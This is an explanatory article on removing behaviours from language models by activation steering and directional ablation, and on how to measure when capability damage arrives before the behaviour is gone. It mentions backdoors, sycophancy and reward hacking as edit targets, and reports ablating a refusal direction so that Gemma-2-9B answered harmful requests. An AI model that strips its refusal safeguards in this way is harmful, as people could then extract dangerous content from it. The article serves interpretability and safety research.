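# When removing a behaviour from a language model damages normal performance first

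## Editing a behaviour out of a model, and what is meant by the cost

Researchers can edit a trained language model to remove one unwanted behaviour, but the edit may damage the rest of what the model does. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), researchers subtracted a single direction linked to refusing requests from the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, an open model made by Google. At half strength, 1% of the model's outputs degenerated into repetition or nonsense. This rose to 50% at full strength and 83% at one and a quarter times full strength. The intended change appeared in no more than 21% of answers at any strength tested.

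Degenerate output of this sort is called collapse. The behaviour researchers want to remove is called the target behaviour. Refusal is a common test case, partly because it is easy to recognise. Other targets include backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in its input; sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong; and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

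### How a model holds a behaviour

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each layer. Large models have dozens of layers. The list often contains several thousand numbers and can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

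Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information to a token from the tokens before it, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The MLP consists of neurons, units that each put out a single number. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, cites evidence that MLPs store many of a model's factual associations. Neither the heads nor the MLP replace the vector they receive. They add to it, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, set out in their work on backdoors:

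h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer number, and the running total h is the residual stream. Later layers read what earlier layers have written to the stream, so a change at one layer can affect all the layers after it.

Many researchers assume that a concept or tendency corresponds to a direction in this space, which is called the linear feature hypothesis. If u is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product h·u gives the amount of the concept or tendency present in h. The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) depends on this hypothesis, as do most edits that work on directions in practice. The hypothesis is unproven, though many successful edits support it.

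The directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, because models appear to represent more features than they have neurons. The usual explanation, which Naseem also gives, is superposition, in which features overlap and a single neuron contributes to several of them. One tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is also a direction, and researchers call these entries features too. Many match something a person can name, such as a topic or a place.

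### Estimating a direction

The usual way of finding the direction for a behaviour is simple. Researchers collect one set of examples that shows the behaviour and one that does not, run the model on both, and average the activations at a chosen layer over each set. The difference between the two averages is the direction:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and u = v / ‖v‖

Kim and colleagues, for instance, compared activations on responses to prompts with and without a backdoor's trigger, averaging over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. They then subtracted from v its component along μ⁻, the average ordinary activation. The resulting direction u is orthogonal to μ⁻, so deleting u leaves that average unchanged, though it can still change the activations for individual ordinary inputs.

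A difference in means picks up every consistent difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the examples of the behaviour are also longer or angrier, v will include length or anger. The behaviour may also share directions with something worth keeping. In the model that Kim and colleagues examined most closely, the backdoor direction overlapped considerably with directions that carry refusal, and deleting the backdoor direction alone made the model more likely to give harmful answers. A change in anything other than the target behaviour is an off-target effect. To avoid this, they estimated four refusal directions and deleted only the part of the backdoor direction at right angles to all four.

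The estimate may also depend on which examples are used. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for a kind of derailed answer twice, on separate halves of its items. The two directions were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For random directions, the figure was 0.01.

### The edits and their strength

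Ablation means deleting an internal part of a model so that it no longer contributes to the output. It began as a way of finding out what a part does, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) still describes it as a standard tool for that purpose. The crudest version sets a whole component to zero. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), researchers zeroed attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion. They first ablated each head alone and ranked the heads, favouring those whose removal reduced sycophancy and preserved accuracy. They then removed the heads cumulatively, one at a time. The strength of the ablation in such an experiment is the number of heads removed. The cost is predictable, because a head that carries the user's opinion may also do quite different work, and zeroing it stops both.

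Directional ablation is finer. It leaves the components in place and subtracts from the activation its component along one direction:

h′ = h − s(h·u)u

An edit of strength s changes the activation's component along u to (1 − s)(h·u) and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If that component starts at 6, a strength of 0.5 reduces it to 3 and a strength of 1 removes it. Strengths above 1 reverse the component's direction, so a strength of 2 changes it to −6. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used a strength of 2, which it called "double ablation", because ordinary ablation had not given reliable results.

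Where an edit is applied matters as much as its strength. A later layer can write the deleted direction back into the residual stream, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated its direction at all 80 layers of the model. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 on one half of the items and from 23 of 50 to 5 on the other. When a random direction of equal length was ablated instead, the counts were 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the chosen direction mattered, but the comparison is uneven because an activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, so ablating one removes less.

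The effect of a given ablation strength also depends on how many layers it is applied at. A strength of 0.5 at one layer leaves half of an early component, while the same strength at ten layers in a row halves it ten times and leaves about a thousandth.

Additive steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

The multiplier a sets the strength of the push, and to suppress a behaviour researchers set a below zero or choose a v that points away from the behaviour. The push does not depend on h, so an input with no trace of the target behaviour gets as large a push as one full of it, whereas directional ablation subtracts little when h contains little of the target direction. Values of a can't be compared directly between studies, because a = 3 means a push three times the length of v, and that length can differ.

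*LoRA-Patch* (2026), a defence against backdoors hidden in adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a model), has two steering coefficients. On Llama-3-8B, raising them generally suppressed the backdoor further, but too much steering harmed performance on benign tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares additive steering with activation capping, which acts only when an activation has drifted into an undesirable region. The argument for capping is that every intervention risks side effects, so intervening less often should cause fewer of them. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* keeps the vector within a set angle of the steering direction and, within that limit, picks the change with the smallest side effects.

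Researchers can also write directional ablation permanently into the weights, the numbers that training fixes. For a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − s·u(uᵀW)

where uᵀW is the part of W that writes along u. With s = 1 the output of W′ has no component along u, whatever the input. This is weight orthogonalisation. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of a direction tied to expressions of distress, researchers applied it to every matrix that writes to the stream, so that the model could not write along the direction anywhere. They also tried projecting the direction out of the activations while the model ran. The practical difference is that an edit to the weights travels with the model and needs no extra computation afterwards.

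### Stand-ins for normal performance

Normal performance is too broad to measure directly. The cheapest stand-in is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gave a probability of 1/20 to every token that appears in the text would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing each time among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers look for damage by measuring how much the edited model's perplexity rises on benign text, meaning ordinary passages unrelated to the target behaviour.

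Others instead measure how probable the edited model's output is according to another model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) strengthened sparse autoencoder features with multipliers up to 20, and discarded outputs that had a perplexity above e⁵ (about 148) under the unedited model, had fewer than five tokens, or repeated one token more than 15 times in a row. The repetition rule is necessary because repetitive text is easy to predict and so can have a low perplexity even when it is broken. This happened in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), where some strongly steered Gemma-3 models kept repeating the same tokens and an external model gave their output a low perplexity. Qwen2.5 drifted into Chinese, and its perplexity passed 2400.

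A multiple-choice benchmark tests knowledge instead. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions from 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics and law. Random guessing scores about 25%. An unchanged score is only limited evidence that an edit did no damage, because a model that can no longer write a sensible page may still pick the right letter.

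Coherence is how far the model's writing makes sense. A grader, usually another language model, scores each answer, often from 0 to 100. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B scored above 50 at a steering strength of 1. Only 63 did at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5, where the mean score was 4.3. Testing only strengths 1 and 5 would have shown little more than that the model broke somewhere between them.

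All of these measures can miss a loss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concerns models that begin to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour. Projecting a small group of directions out of the activations during fine-tuning cut the broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while the random control left it at 27.5%. The same projection also reduced the model's adherence to the narrow behaviour from 0.902 to zero. The edit was specific, in that a random one had almost no effect, but it also prevented the model from learning the behaviour it was being fine-tuned on.

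### The term "alignment tax"

The name for this cost, "alignment tax", is older than most of these edits. The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term then meant the cost of making an AI system safe in general, and *pop culture alignment research and taxes* counts delay and expense as well as lost performance. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: get people to pay it, or find methods that lower it.

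Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the effect on normal performance in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested models with and without a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores on Python coding problems but raised those of the two largest. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. They also trained models to imitate the effect of the prompt, but this was a modest intervention, and they warned that more intensive ones might reduce performance more.

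In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the term "alignment tax" to a full course of alignment training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human rankings of its answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original kind of training text recovered most of the loss. The researchers wanted the tax to be low because a high one might discourage developers from adopting the method and give them an incentive to leave very capable systems unaligned.

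A loss of this kind resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, and Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) treated it as such in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. As they trained the small model OpenLLaMA-3B, its reward rose while its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Of the remedies they compared, averaging the weights from before and after the training worked best. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes forgetting, which destroys a capability, from the alignment tax, which only suppresses it. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the two are hard to tell apart after a long training run.

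For a single edit, the alignment tax is the capability lost through that edit alone. This loss is easier to isolate than the loss from fine-tuning, because researchers can compare the same model with and without the edit, and nothing else has changed. It is also easier to undo. Fine-tuning changes many weights over many steps, and what it overwrites can be recovered only through more training or from a saved copy. An edit made while the model runs leaves the weights unchanged, so setting its strength to zero restores the original model. An edit to the weights lasts, but it subtracts a known component, which anyone who kept a copy of it can add back.

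Some recent definitions come close to this narrower sense. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) scales an intervention's side effects by the improvement it achieved on its target. Tying the cost to a stated benefit is sensible, because an edit too weak to change the behaviour may well do no damage. Effective edits can also do little damage. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists interventions that made models more truthful, or more or less sycophantic, while their general benchmark scores held up. The cost of a given edit depends on whether the target behaviour or normal performance declines first as the edit gets stronger.

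## The two thresholds, and how their order is decided

Two curves settle which comes first. Let B(s) be the rate of the target behaviour when the model runs with an edit of strength s. Let C(s) be the model's normal performance at the same strength, on any scale where higher is better. Before measuring either curve, a researcher chooses a level β at which the behaviour counts as removed, and a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable loss of performance. Then:

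suppression threshold s_B = the lowest s at which B(s) ≤ β

damage threshold s_C = the lowest s at which C(0) − C(s) > τ

The usable range of edit strengths runs from s_B to s_C. If s_C is lower than s_B, the range is empty, because an edit strong enough to remove the behaviour also lowers performance by more than the researcher was willing to accept.

### A worked example

Take an invented case. A model shows the target behaviour in 40% of its answers, and each unit of strength lowers that rate by 50 percentage points. The edit also raises the model's loss on benign text. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, measured in nats. The two curves are

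B(s) = 0.40 − 0.50s

increase in loss = 0.04s²

If the behaviour counts as removed at a rate of 5%, the rate has to fall by 35 points, so the suppression threshold is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. If the researcher tolerates a loss increase of 0.01 nats, the damage threshold is s = √(0.01/0.04) = 0.5. The behaviour still appears in 15% of answers at that point, so damage comes first and the usable range is empty. If another researcher tolerates 0.04 nats, the damage threshold is 1.0 and the usable range is from 0.7 to 1.0.

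The model and the edit are the same in both cases. The order switches at a tolerance of 0.0196 nats, the increase in loss at s = 0.7. Tolerances on either side of that figure are defensible, since 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1% and 0.04 nats raises it by about 4%. The order also depends on what rate of the behaviour is acceptable. If 20% is acceptable, the suppression threshold is 0.4, and even the stricter tolerance leaves a usable range from 0.4 to 0.5.

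For any curves of this shape, where the behaviour falls by b per unit of strength and loss rises by ks², the usable range exists when

τ > k·((B(0) − β)/b)²

Because of the square, a direction that removes the behaviour twice as fast needs only a quarter of the tolerance.

A finding that damage came first therefore means little unless the level and the tolerance are stated with it. Researchers should fix both before seeing the curves, because choosing them afterwards often lets them produce whichever order they like.

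The choice of tolerance matters less when performance drops suddenly. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of steering a model's values during conversations, found that Llama-8B's coherence fell sharply between steering strengths 3 and 4, so most sensible tolerances would put the damage threshold between those strengths. Llama-70B degraded more gradually, moderately at 4 and severely at 5, so a strict researcher and a lenient one could easily disagree about its damage threshold.

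One remedy is to report several tolerances. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-C (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage). For each strength, the researchers computed a 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on each benchmark, and they accepted the strength only if the worst of the three bounds stayed within the tolerance. This rule is cautious and can reject a harmless strength when a small test set makes the interval wide. The researchers also included strength zero as an option, so they could recommend no edit. However, they chose the layer only for its effect on behaviour, and another layer might have had a wider usable range.

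The suppression threshold also needs care when the search doesn't find one. *Look Before You Steer* defines a threshold for amplifying a behaviour as the lowest multiplier that shifts the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and rechecks it with shifts of 5, 15 and 20 points. For features that never produced the shift, the researchers recorded the threshold as above 20, the largest multiplier they tried. Statisticians call such a value censored. A censored suppression threshold can still show which came first. If performance broke down at 5 and the behaviour persisted up to 20, damage came before suppression, even though the exact suppression threshold is unknown.

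In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) applies the same comparison to edits of single neurons and concedes that it is close to a definition. The harder question is therefore whether anyone can predict the two thresholds before making the edit.

### Why weak edits should cost little

The straight line and the parabola in the worked example come from a theoretical analysis of additive steering in a simplified language model, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026). The model has no layers. It learns an unconstrained vector for each context and uses a single matrix to turn that vector into next-token probabilities. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from any other concept. The steering vector is a difference in means.

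In this model steering has a simple effect. It multiplies the probability of each token z by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

p_s(z) = p(z)·exp(s·M(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(s·M(z′))

M(z) measures how strongly the token goes with the concept. It is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that do not. Differentiating the loss for one context gives

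slope of the loss = (average of M under the steered model) − (average of M in the training data)

If the model has learned the training data perfectly, its unsteered probabilities match the data and the two averages are equal. The slope at s = 0 is therefore zero. As s grows, the slope increases at a rate equal to the variance of M, so for small s

increase in loss ≈ ½·V·s²

where V is that variance, averaged over contexts. (In the worked example V is 0.08.) The intuition is that a perfectly trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat, and a small step in any direction hardly raises it.

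The behaviour, by contrast, generally has a nonzero slope at s = 0. If F is the total probability of the concept's tokens, its slope is F(1 − F) times the difference between the average M of tokens inside the concept and the average M of those outside. Steering towards the concept raises F along an S-shaped curve, and steering away lowers it.

Halving a weak edit halves its effect on the behaviour but cuts the damage to a quarter, so weak edits do little damage relative to their effect. A weak edit may still not be enough, because the invented model follows both laws exactly and has an empty usable range under the stricter tolerance.

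The S-shape also makes the last traces of a behaviour hard to remove. Suppose the difference in average M stays constant, so that each unit of strength shifts the log-odds of the behaviour by the same amount. Reducing the behaviour from 40% to 5% takes a shift of about 2.5, and reducing it from 40% to 0.5% takes about 4.9. The second target needs 1.9 times the strength and, if the quadratic law still holds at that strength, causes 3.7 times the loss.

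Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) described a similar picture earlier in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They assumed that the steering vector separates good answers from bad ones and acts as random noise on unrelated questions. From this they derived an S-shaped lower limit on how well the model behaves, and an upper limit on its chance of answering correctly, which falls with the square of the steering strength. They noted that a model that starts out behaving badly almost all the time needs considerable steering before the linear effect begins. The upper limit can't show that weak edits do little damage, because actual performance may be well below it, so the evidence for that comes from experiments. On Llama 2 13B, a coefficient of 2.5 turned the average behaviour score from negative to positive, while the probability of correct MMLU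 answers fell roughly along a parabola. Wolf and colleagues called the loss at that point "not too great", but had not set a tolerance for it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They steered each towards concepts such as joy and sycophancy, and measured loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model the loss curve was U-shaped around zero steering strength. The behaviour curves were mostly S-shaped, with more exceptions when the researchers steered early layers. At large strengths the loss levelled off. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else in the stream and the model's predictions no longer depend on the prompt. The plateau is a sign of complete collapse, but a researcher who sampled only that part of the curve might mistake it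 for stability.

### When the theory fails

The zero slope depends on the model matching the data on which the researcher measures loss. Real models don't match even their training data perfectly, and benign text may be quite unlike that data. The two averages of M then differ at s = 0, and the loss curve has a linear term as well:

increase in loss = c·s + 0.04s²

In the worked example, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats, c = 0.02 would lower the damage threshold from 0.5 to 0.31. With c = −0.02, the edit would at first improve the model's predictions, and the damage threshold would rise to 0.81, above the suppression threshold of 0.7. A small slope at zero would therefore be enough to reverse the order. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance, which is true under their assumptions but not in general. The U-shapes they found suggest that c is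 usually small for web text. A benchmark score, however, need not be flat at zero, because training does not directly minimise errors on the benchmark.

The strength of the edit must also be able to shrink smoothly to zero. Additive steering and partial directional ablation both meet this condition. The proof covers only additive steering, but the valley argument should extend to partial directional ablation. Removing whole attention heads does not meet the condition, because the smallest possible edit removes one head, which may already do substantial damage.

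Another weakness is that V is an average. If an edit disturbs only one context in a hundred, the average loss barely changes, but someone who works mainly in that context gets a much worse model. The best strength also varies from prompt to prompt. In the theory, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as strength increases, and the peak comes at a different strength in each context.

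Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the lower strength that most affects behaviour while keeping the rise in loss within a set limit. The limit has to be chosen first, and finding the right strength still requires a search.

### Half-maximal strength

Pharmacologists describe a drug's potency by its EC50, the concentration that produces half of its maximum effect. An edit's EC50 can be defined in the same way, as the strength that produces half of the edit's maximum effect. It differs from the suppression threshold because it is defined by the edit's own maximum effect, not by a target rate. If an edit can lower a behaviour from 40% to 10% and no further, its EC50 is the strength at which the rate is 25%, but it has no suppression threshold for a target of 5%.

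Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, used EC50 to test whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent, calling tools over several turns. Researchers had usually compared the two settings by their gain, which is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at one strength. Pinto objects that a measurement at one strength cannot separate how potent an edit is from how large its effect can get.

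Two edits can have the same effect at one strength but very different suppression thresholds. Consider two hypothetical edits, one that can lower a behaviour by at most 60 percentage points and has an EC50 of 2, and another that can lower it by at most 90 points and has an EC50 of 4. If the effect at strength s is the maximum times s/(s + EC50), both edits lower the behaviour by 30 points at s = 2. But if removal requires a drop of 55 points, the suppression threshold is 22 for the first edit and about 6.3 for the second.

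The measured gains were just as ambiguous. In all five model-and-vector combinations that Pinto could use for this comparison, the gain was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. On Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so whether the agent setting seemed to weaken or strengthen the edit depended on the strength chosen. At selected strengths, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had nearly equal gains, 1.00 and 1.04, although their EC50s had moved in opposite directions.

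For vectors that induced refusal, the midpoints of the fitted curves were:

| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

The shift for Qwen2.5-3B is indistinguishable from zero. The fall for the two larger Qwen and Gemma models is clear, so a strength calibrated in chat affects the agent much more strongly than intended. The rise for Llama is less certain, because the confidence interval just included zero when Pinto refitted the curve under a stricter rule about which strengths to include. Activations were about 9 to 14% smaller in the agent setting in every model Pinto checked, so their overall size alone can't explain why the EC50 rose in one model and fell in others.

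A shift in the EC50 is also only a rough guide to the shift in a suppression threshold. In three of the five combinations, the distance between the chat and agent curves at a quarter of the full response differed from the distance at three quarters, so a threshold close to complete removal could shift by more or less than the EC50 does.

The raw strengths in the table are not comparable between models. Gemma's EC50 fell by 886 units and Qwen2.5-7B's by 12, but the two falls are almost the same proportionally. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) puts seven models on one scale by dividing each coefficient by the length of the average difference between the two sets of activations that defined the direction. On this scale, a value of 1 moves an activation by as much as the two sets differ on average.

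### A midpoint beyond collapse

One of Pinto's results shows how collapse can distort a fitted curve. For OLMo-2-7B with a vector that induced refusal, the fitted midpoint was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent setting, a shift of 20.4 that would have been the largest increase in the study.

In the raw data for the agent setting, the measured response reached 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43, while the share of coherent outputs fell from 23% to 1%. The model had collapsed, and the fitting procedure, designed for one smooth curve, fitted the decline. Its midpoint therefore marked the strength at which the text became incoherent. When Pinto instead used the strength at which the response first crossed one half, the shift was −3.6, opposite in sign to the fitted shift. Pinto excluded the case and did not treat −3.6 as a corrected value.

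In this experiment, collapse made a successful edit look as if it had stopped working, but in a removal experiment it would usually make the edit look more successful than it was. Nonsense rarely contains the target behaviour, so B(s) can fall below any level because the model has stopped producing sentences, and a careless judge may count that as success. The definitions give some protection if the researcher measures C(s) separately, because a suppression threshold above the damage threshold is no evidence that the edit specifically removed the behaviour.

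Collapse can also hide an effect. In one condition of *Model vs. User*, steering a Qwen model between two values produced a shift of −0.75 at strength 3 but only −0.36 at strength 5, where the model's coherence score fell to 26. The researchers call their chosen strength "a convention, not an optimum".

### Curves with other shapes

The usable range is easiest to interpret when the behaviour and performance both decline steadily, but Yap (2026) found in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* that they may not do so. He steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B with vectors meant to strengthen five traits, including autonomy and eagerness to use tools, and tested each vector at strengths 1, 2 and 3 on 50 agent tasks. All five vectors made the model ask the user for help less often, so asking can stand in for the target behaviour. As a sign of incoherence, Yap counted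 the tasks in which the model called no tool. This sign is rough because asking the user counts as a tool call, and the unedited model already made no call in 38% of tasks.

The autonomy vector fits the definitions well. At strength 2, requests for help fell from 1.04 per task to 0.12, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The model called no tool in 30% of tasks at strength 2, 36% at strength 3, and 100% above strength 5. Yap calls this shape an inverted U because the useful effect grows with strength and then disappears abruptly. The deference vector had the same shape but a much narrower range of useful strengths. When Yap applied it only while the model read the prompt, strength 1 did little, strength 2 worked, and at strength 3 the model called no tool in 84% of tasks.

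With the vector for tool use, the damage rose and then fell as strength increased. At strength 2, the share of tasks without a tool call rose above its unedited level to 58%. At strength 3 it fell to 26%, and the model made 4.26 calls per task, against 1.34 originally. Yap calls this a phase transition. The damage threshold is defined as the first crossing, so for most tolerances it lies at or below 2, and strength 3 is outside the usable range even though it scores better. Excluding strength 3 seems right here, because 88% of the calls at that strength were web searches, so the model's behaviour had not returned to normal. The fall at strength 3 may be partly due to chance, since the test covered 50 tasks and three strengths.

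The vectors for persistence and risk-taking only suppressed behaviour. The model asked for help less often but did not take other actions instead. In the risk-taking condition that Yap reports, it called no tool in 70% of tasks. Requests for help fell because the model became less active in general, so counting only those requests would make the edit look like a success. Changing the strength of the edit would not reduce the requests without also reducing other activity.

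Yap could not predict the shape of a vector's curve from how well its probe detected the trait. The probes for tool use and risk-taking were almost equally accurate, but only the tool-use vector redirected the model. The size of the push did not predict the shape either. At strength 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream, and the model still called a tool in 74% of tasks. The deference vector was 10.2 times that size, and the output collapsed completely when Yap applied it to every token. A vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length.

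In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector to do a different task at each of four sizes. One size made the model write with negative sentiment, and each of the others produced only its own effect. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for one task, and their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. Both results count against the linear feature hypothesis, which Hewitt calls the linear representation hypothesis. They also contrast with the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which more steering always brings more of the target concept.

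Hewitt used gradient descent to find a direction with this odd property, and one objection is that a difference in means between two sets of examples might never have it. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural than optimised vectors, and he invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. His result proves that directions with the odd property exist, but not that they are common. The mostly S-shaped curves from eleven models suggest that ordinary steering vectors are better behaved.

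If B(s) can fall, rise and fall again, a result at one strength is weaker evidence about another. The behaviour may return inside the usable range, so a researcher has to check the strength that will be used, even when it lies between the two thresholds. A stronger edit might also introduce a new behaviour that neither B(s) nor C(s) measures. For example, a model could turn gloomy at strength 3 while keeping its MMLU score and showing none of the target behaviour.

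## How to measure removal and damage

To find the two thresholds, researchers have to score thousands of answers, usually with another model. These judges can fail badly on broken text. *Centered Ablation* tested two widely used safety classifiers on answers that Gemma-2-9B gave to 240 harmful requests after its refusal direction was ablated. Half of the answers had collapsed into broken text. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of the collapsed answers harmful, while Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled 98.3% of them harmful. The two classifiers roughly agreed on the fluent half.

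The edit was meant to stop refusals, so a harmful answer counted as a success. Collapse made the edit look like a failure under HarmBench and almost perfect under Llama-Guard. The researchers also tested a corrected version of the edit, which caused collapse in only 1% of answers. Under Llama-Guard, the standard edit had a success rate of 64.8% even though it broke the model, while the corrected one had 18.4%. When they counted every collapsed answer as a failure, the rates became 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

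This is fluent-only scoring, and it needs a separate test for collapse. The researchers counted an answer of at least 200 bytes as collapsed if zlib, a standard compression library, shrank it to less than a fifth of its original size. Ordinary prose of that length shrinks to 40–60% of its original size, while a phrase repeated many times shrinks to almost nothing. The test takes little compute and needs no judge, but it detects only repetition. A model that drifts into another language or strings unrelated words together could pass, so researchers still need a perplexity check or a coherence score.

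### Collapsed text and the suppression threshold

Collapse can pass for removal. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers before and after a strong edit:

| Answers | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fluent, with the target behaviour | 40 | 20 |
| Fluent, without it | 60 | 30 |
| Collapsed | 0 | 50 |

The edit broke half of the 100 answers and did not remove the target behaviour. The rate appears to have fallen from 40% to 20% only because the broken answers are included in the total. Among the 50 fluent answers, 20 still show the behaviour, which is 40%.

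Excluding collapsed answers can also give a misleading result. Directional ablation subtracts most from the activations with the largest component along the direction, so it may break the answers that would have shown the behaviour. Suppose 40 of 100 answers would have shown it. If those 40 collapsed and the other 60 stayed fluent, the rate among fluent answers would be zero, even though the model had not learned to do anything better on those 40 prompts.

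A stricter rule counts the behaviour as removed only when an answer is fluent and free of it. If r(s) is the share of such answers at strength s, then

strict suppression threshold = the lowest s at which 1 − r(s) ≤ β

In the two invented cases, 1 − r(s) is 70% and 40%, so neither edit improves on the original 40%. The collapse rate still has to appear beside this figure, because 1 − r(s) counts both answers that broke and answers that kept the behaviour, and the remedies differ. A stronger edit might remove more of the behaviour but would probably break more answers.

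Counting characteristic words is an easier way to measure some behaviours, but it can overstate or understate how much of the behaviour was removed. *Centered Ablation* also tried to remove happiness, sadness and fear from stories written by three models. At a strength of 3, its corrected edit cut the emotion's vocabulary by 60% on average, but the share of stories in which a judge found the emotion fell by only 19 percentage points. The standard edit raised the count of emotion words by 470%, because Gemma-2-9B began repeating them, even though the share of stories judged to contain the emotion fell by 21 points. The judge named the right emotion in only 66% of labelled stories, though guessing would have scored about 8%.

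### What multiple-choice tests miss

To check for damage, the same researchers applied three versions of their edit to eight models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and gave each edited model 1,000 MMLU questions. No score moved by more than 0.7 percentage points. They also compared the edited and unedited models' answers to 100 ordinary instructions, and counted an answer as rewritten if the two texts had a similarity below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard edit rewrote 87.5% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, while the model's MMLU score rose from 56.4% to 57.1%.

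An edit can damage written answers more than MMLU scores because, to answer an MMLU question, the model only has to score the right letter above three others. If the right letter leads by 3 and the edit narrows the lead by 2, the answer stays the same. A written answer gives the edit many more chances to change the output. If an edit changed each token with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one change (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the answer.

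The 87.5% figure is evidence of change but not, by itself, of damage, because a rewritten answer may be just as good. *Centered Ablation* mostly supports this. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, compared edited and unedited answers in both orders, and a win or loss counted only if the two verdicts agreed. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and edit, wins and losses differed by no more than 10 percentage points. For Gemma-2-2B under the standard edit, the edited answers won 0.5 percentage points more often than they lost.

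MMLU did not detect the one clear loss of quality in the experiment. One variant of the edit made Gemma-2-9B's answers worse in 28% of comparisons and better in 4.5%, yet the edited model scored 70.0% on MMLU, against 69.8% for the unedited model. There may also have been smaller losses that the judge was not sensitive enough to detect. It recorded ties in 68% to 88% of comparisons, including every case where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Under the standard edit, Llama-3.1-8B had a net loss of 10 points in the comparisons, which would exceed many reasonable tolerances, but its MMLU score was unchanged at 64.0%.

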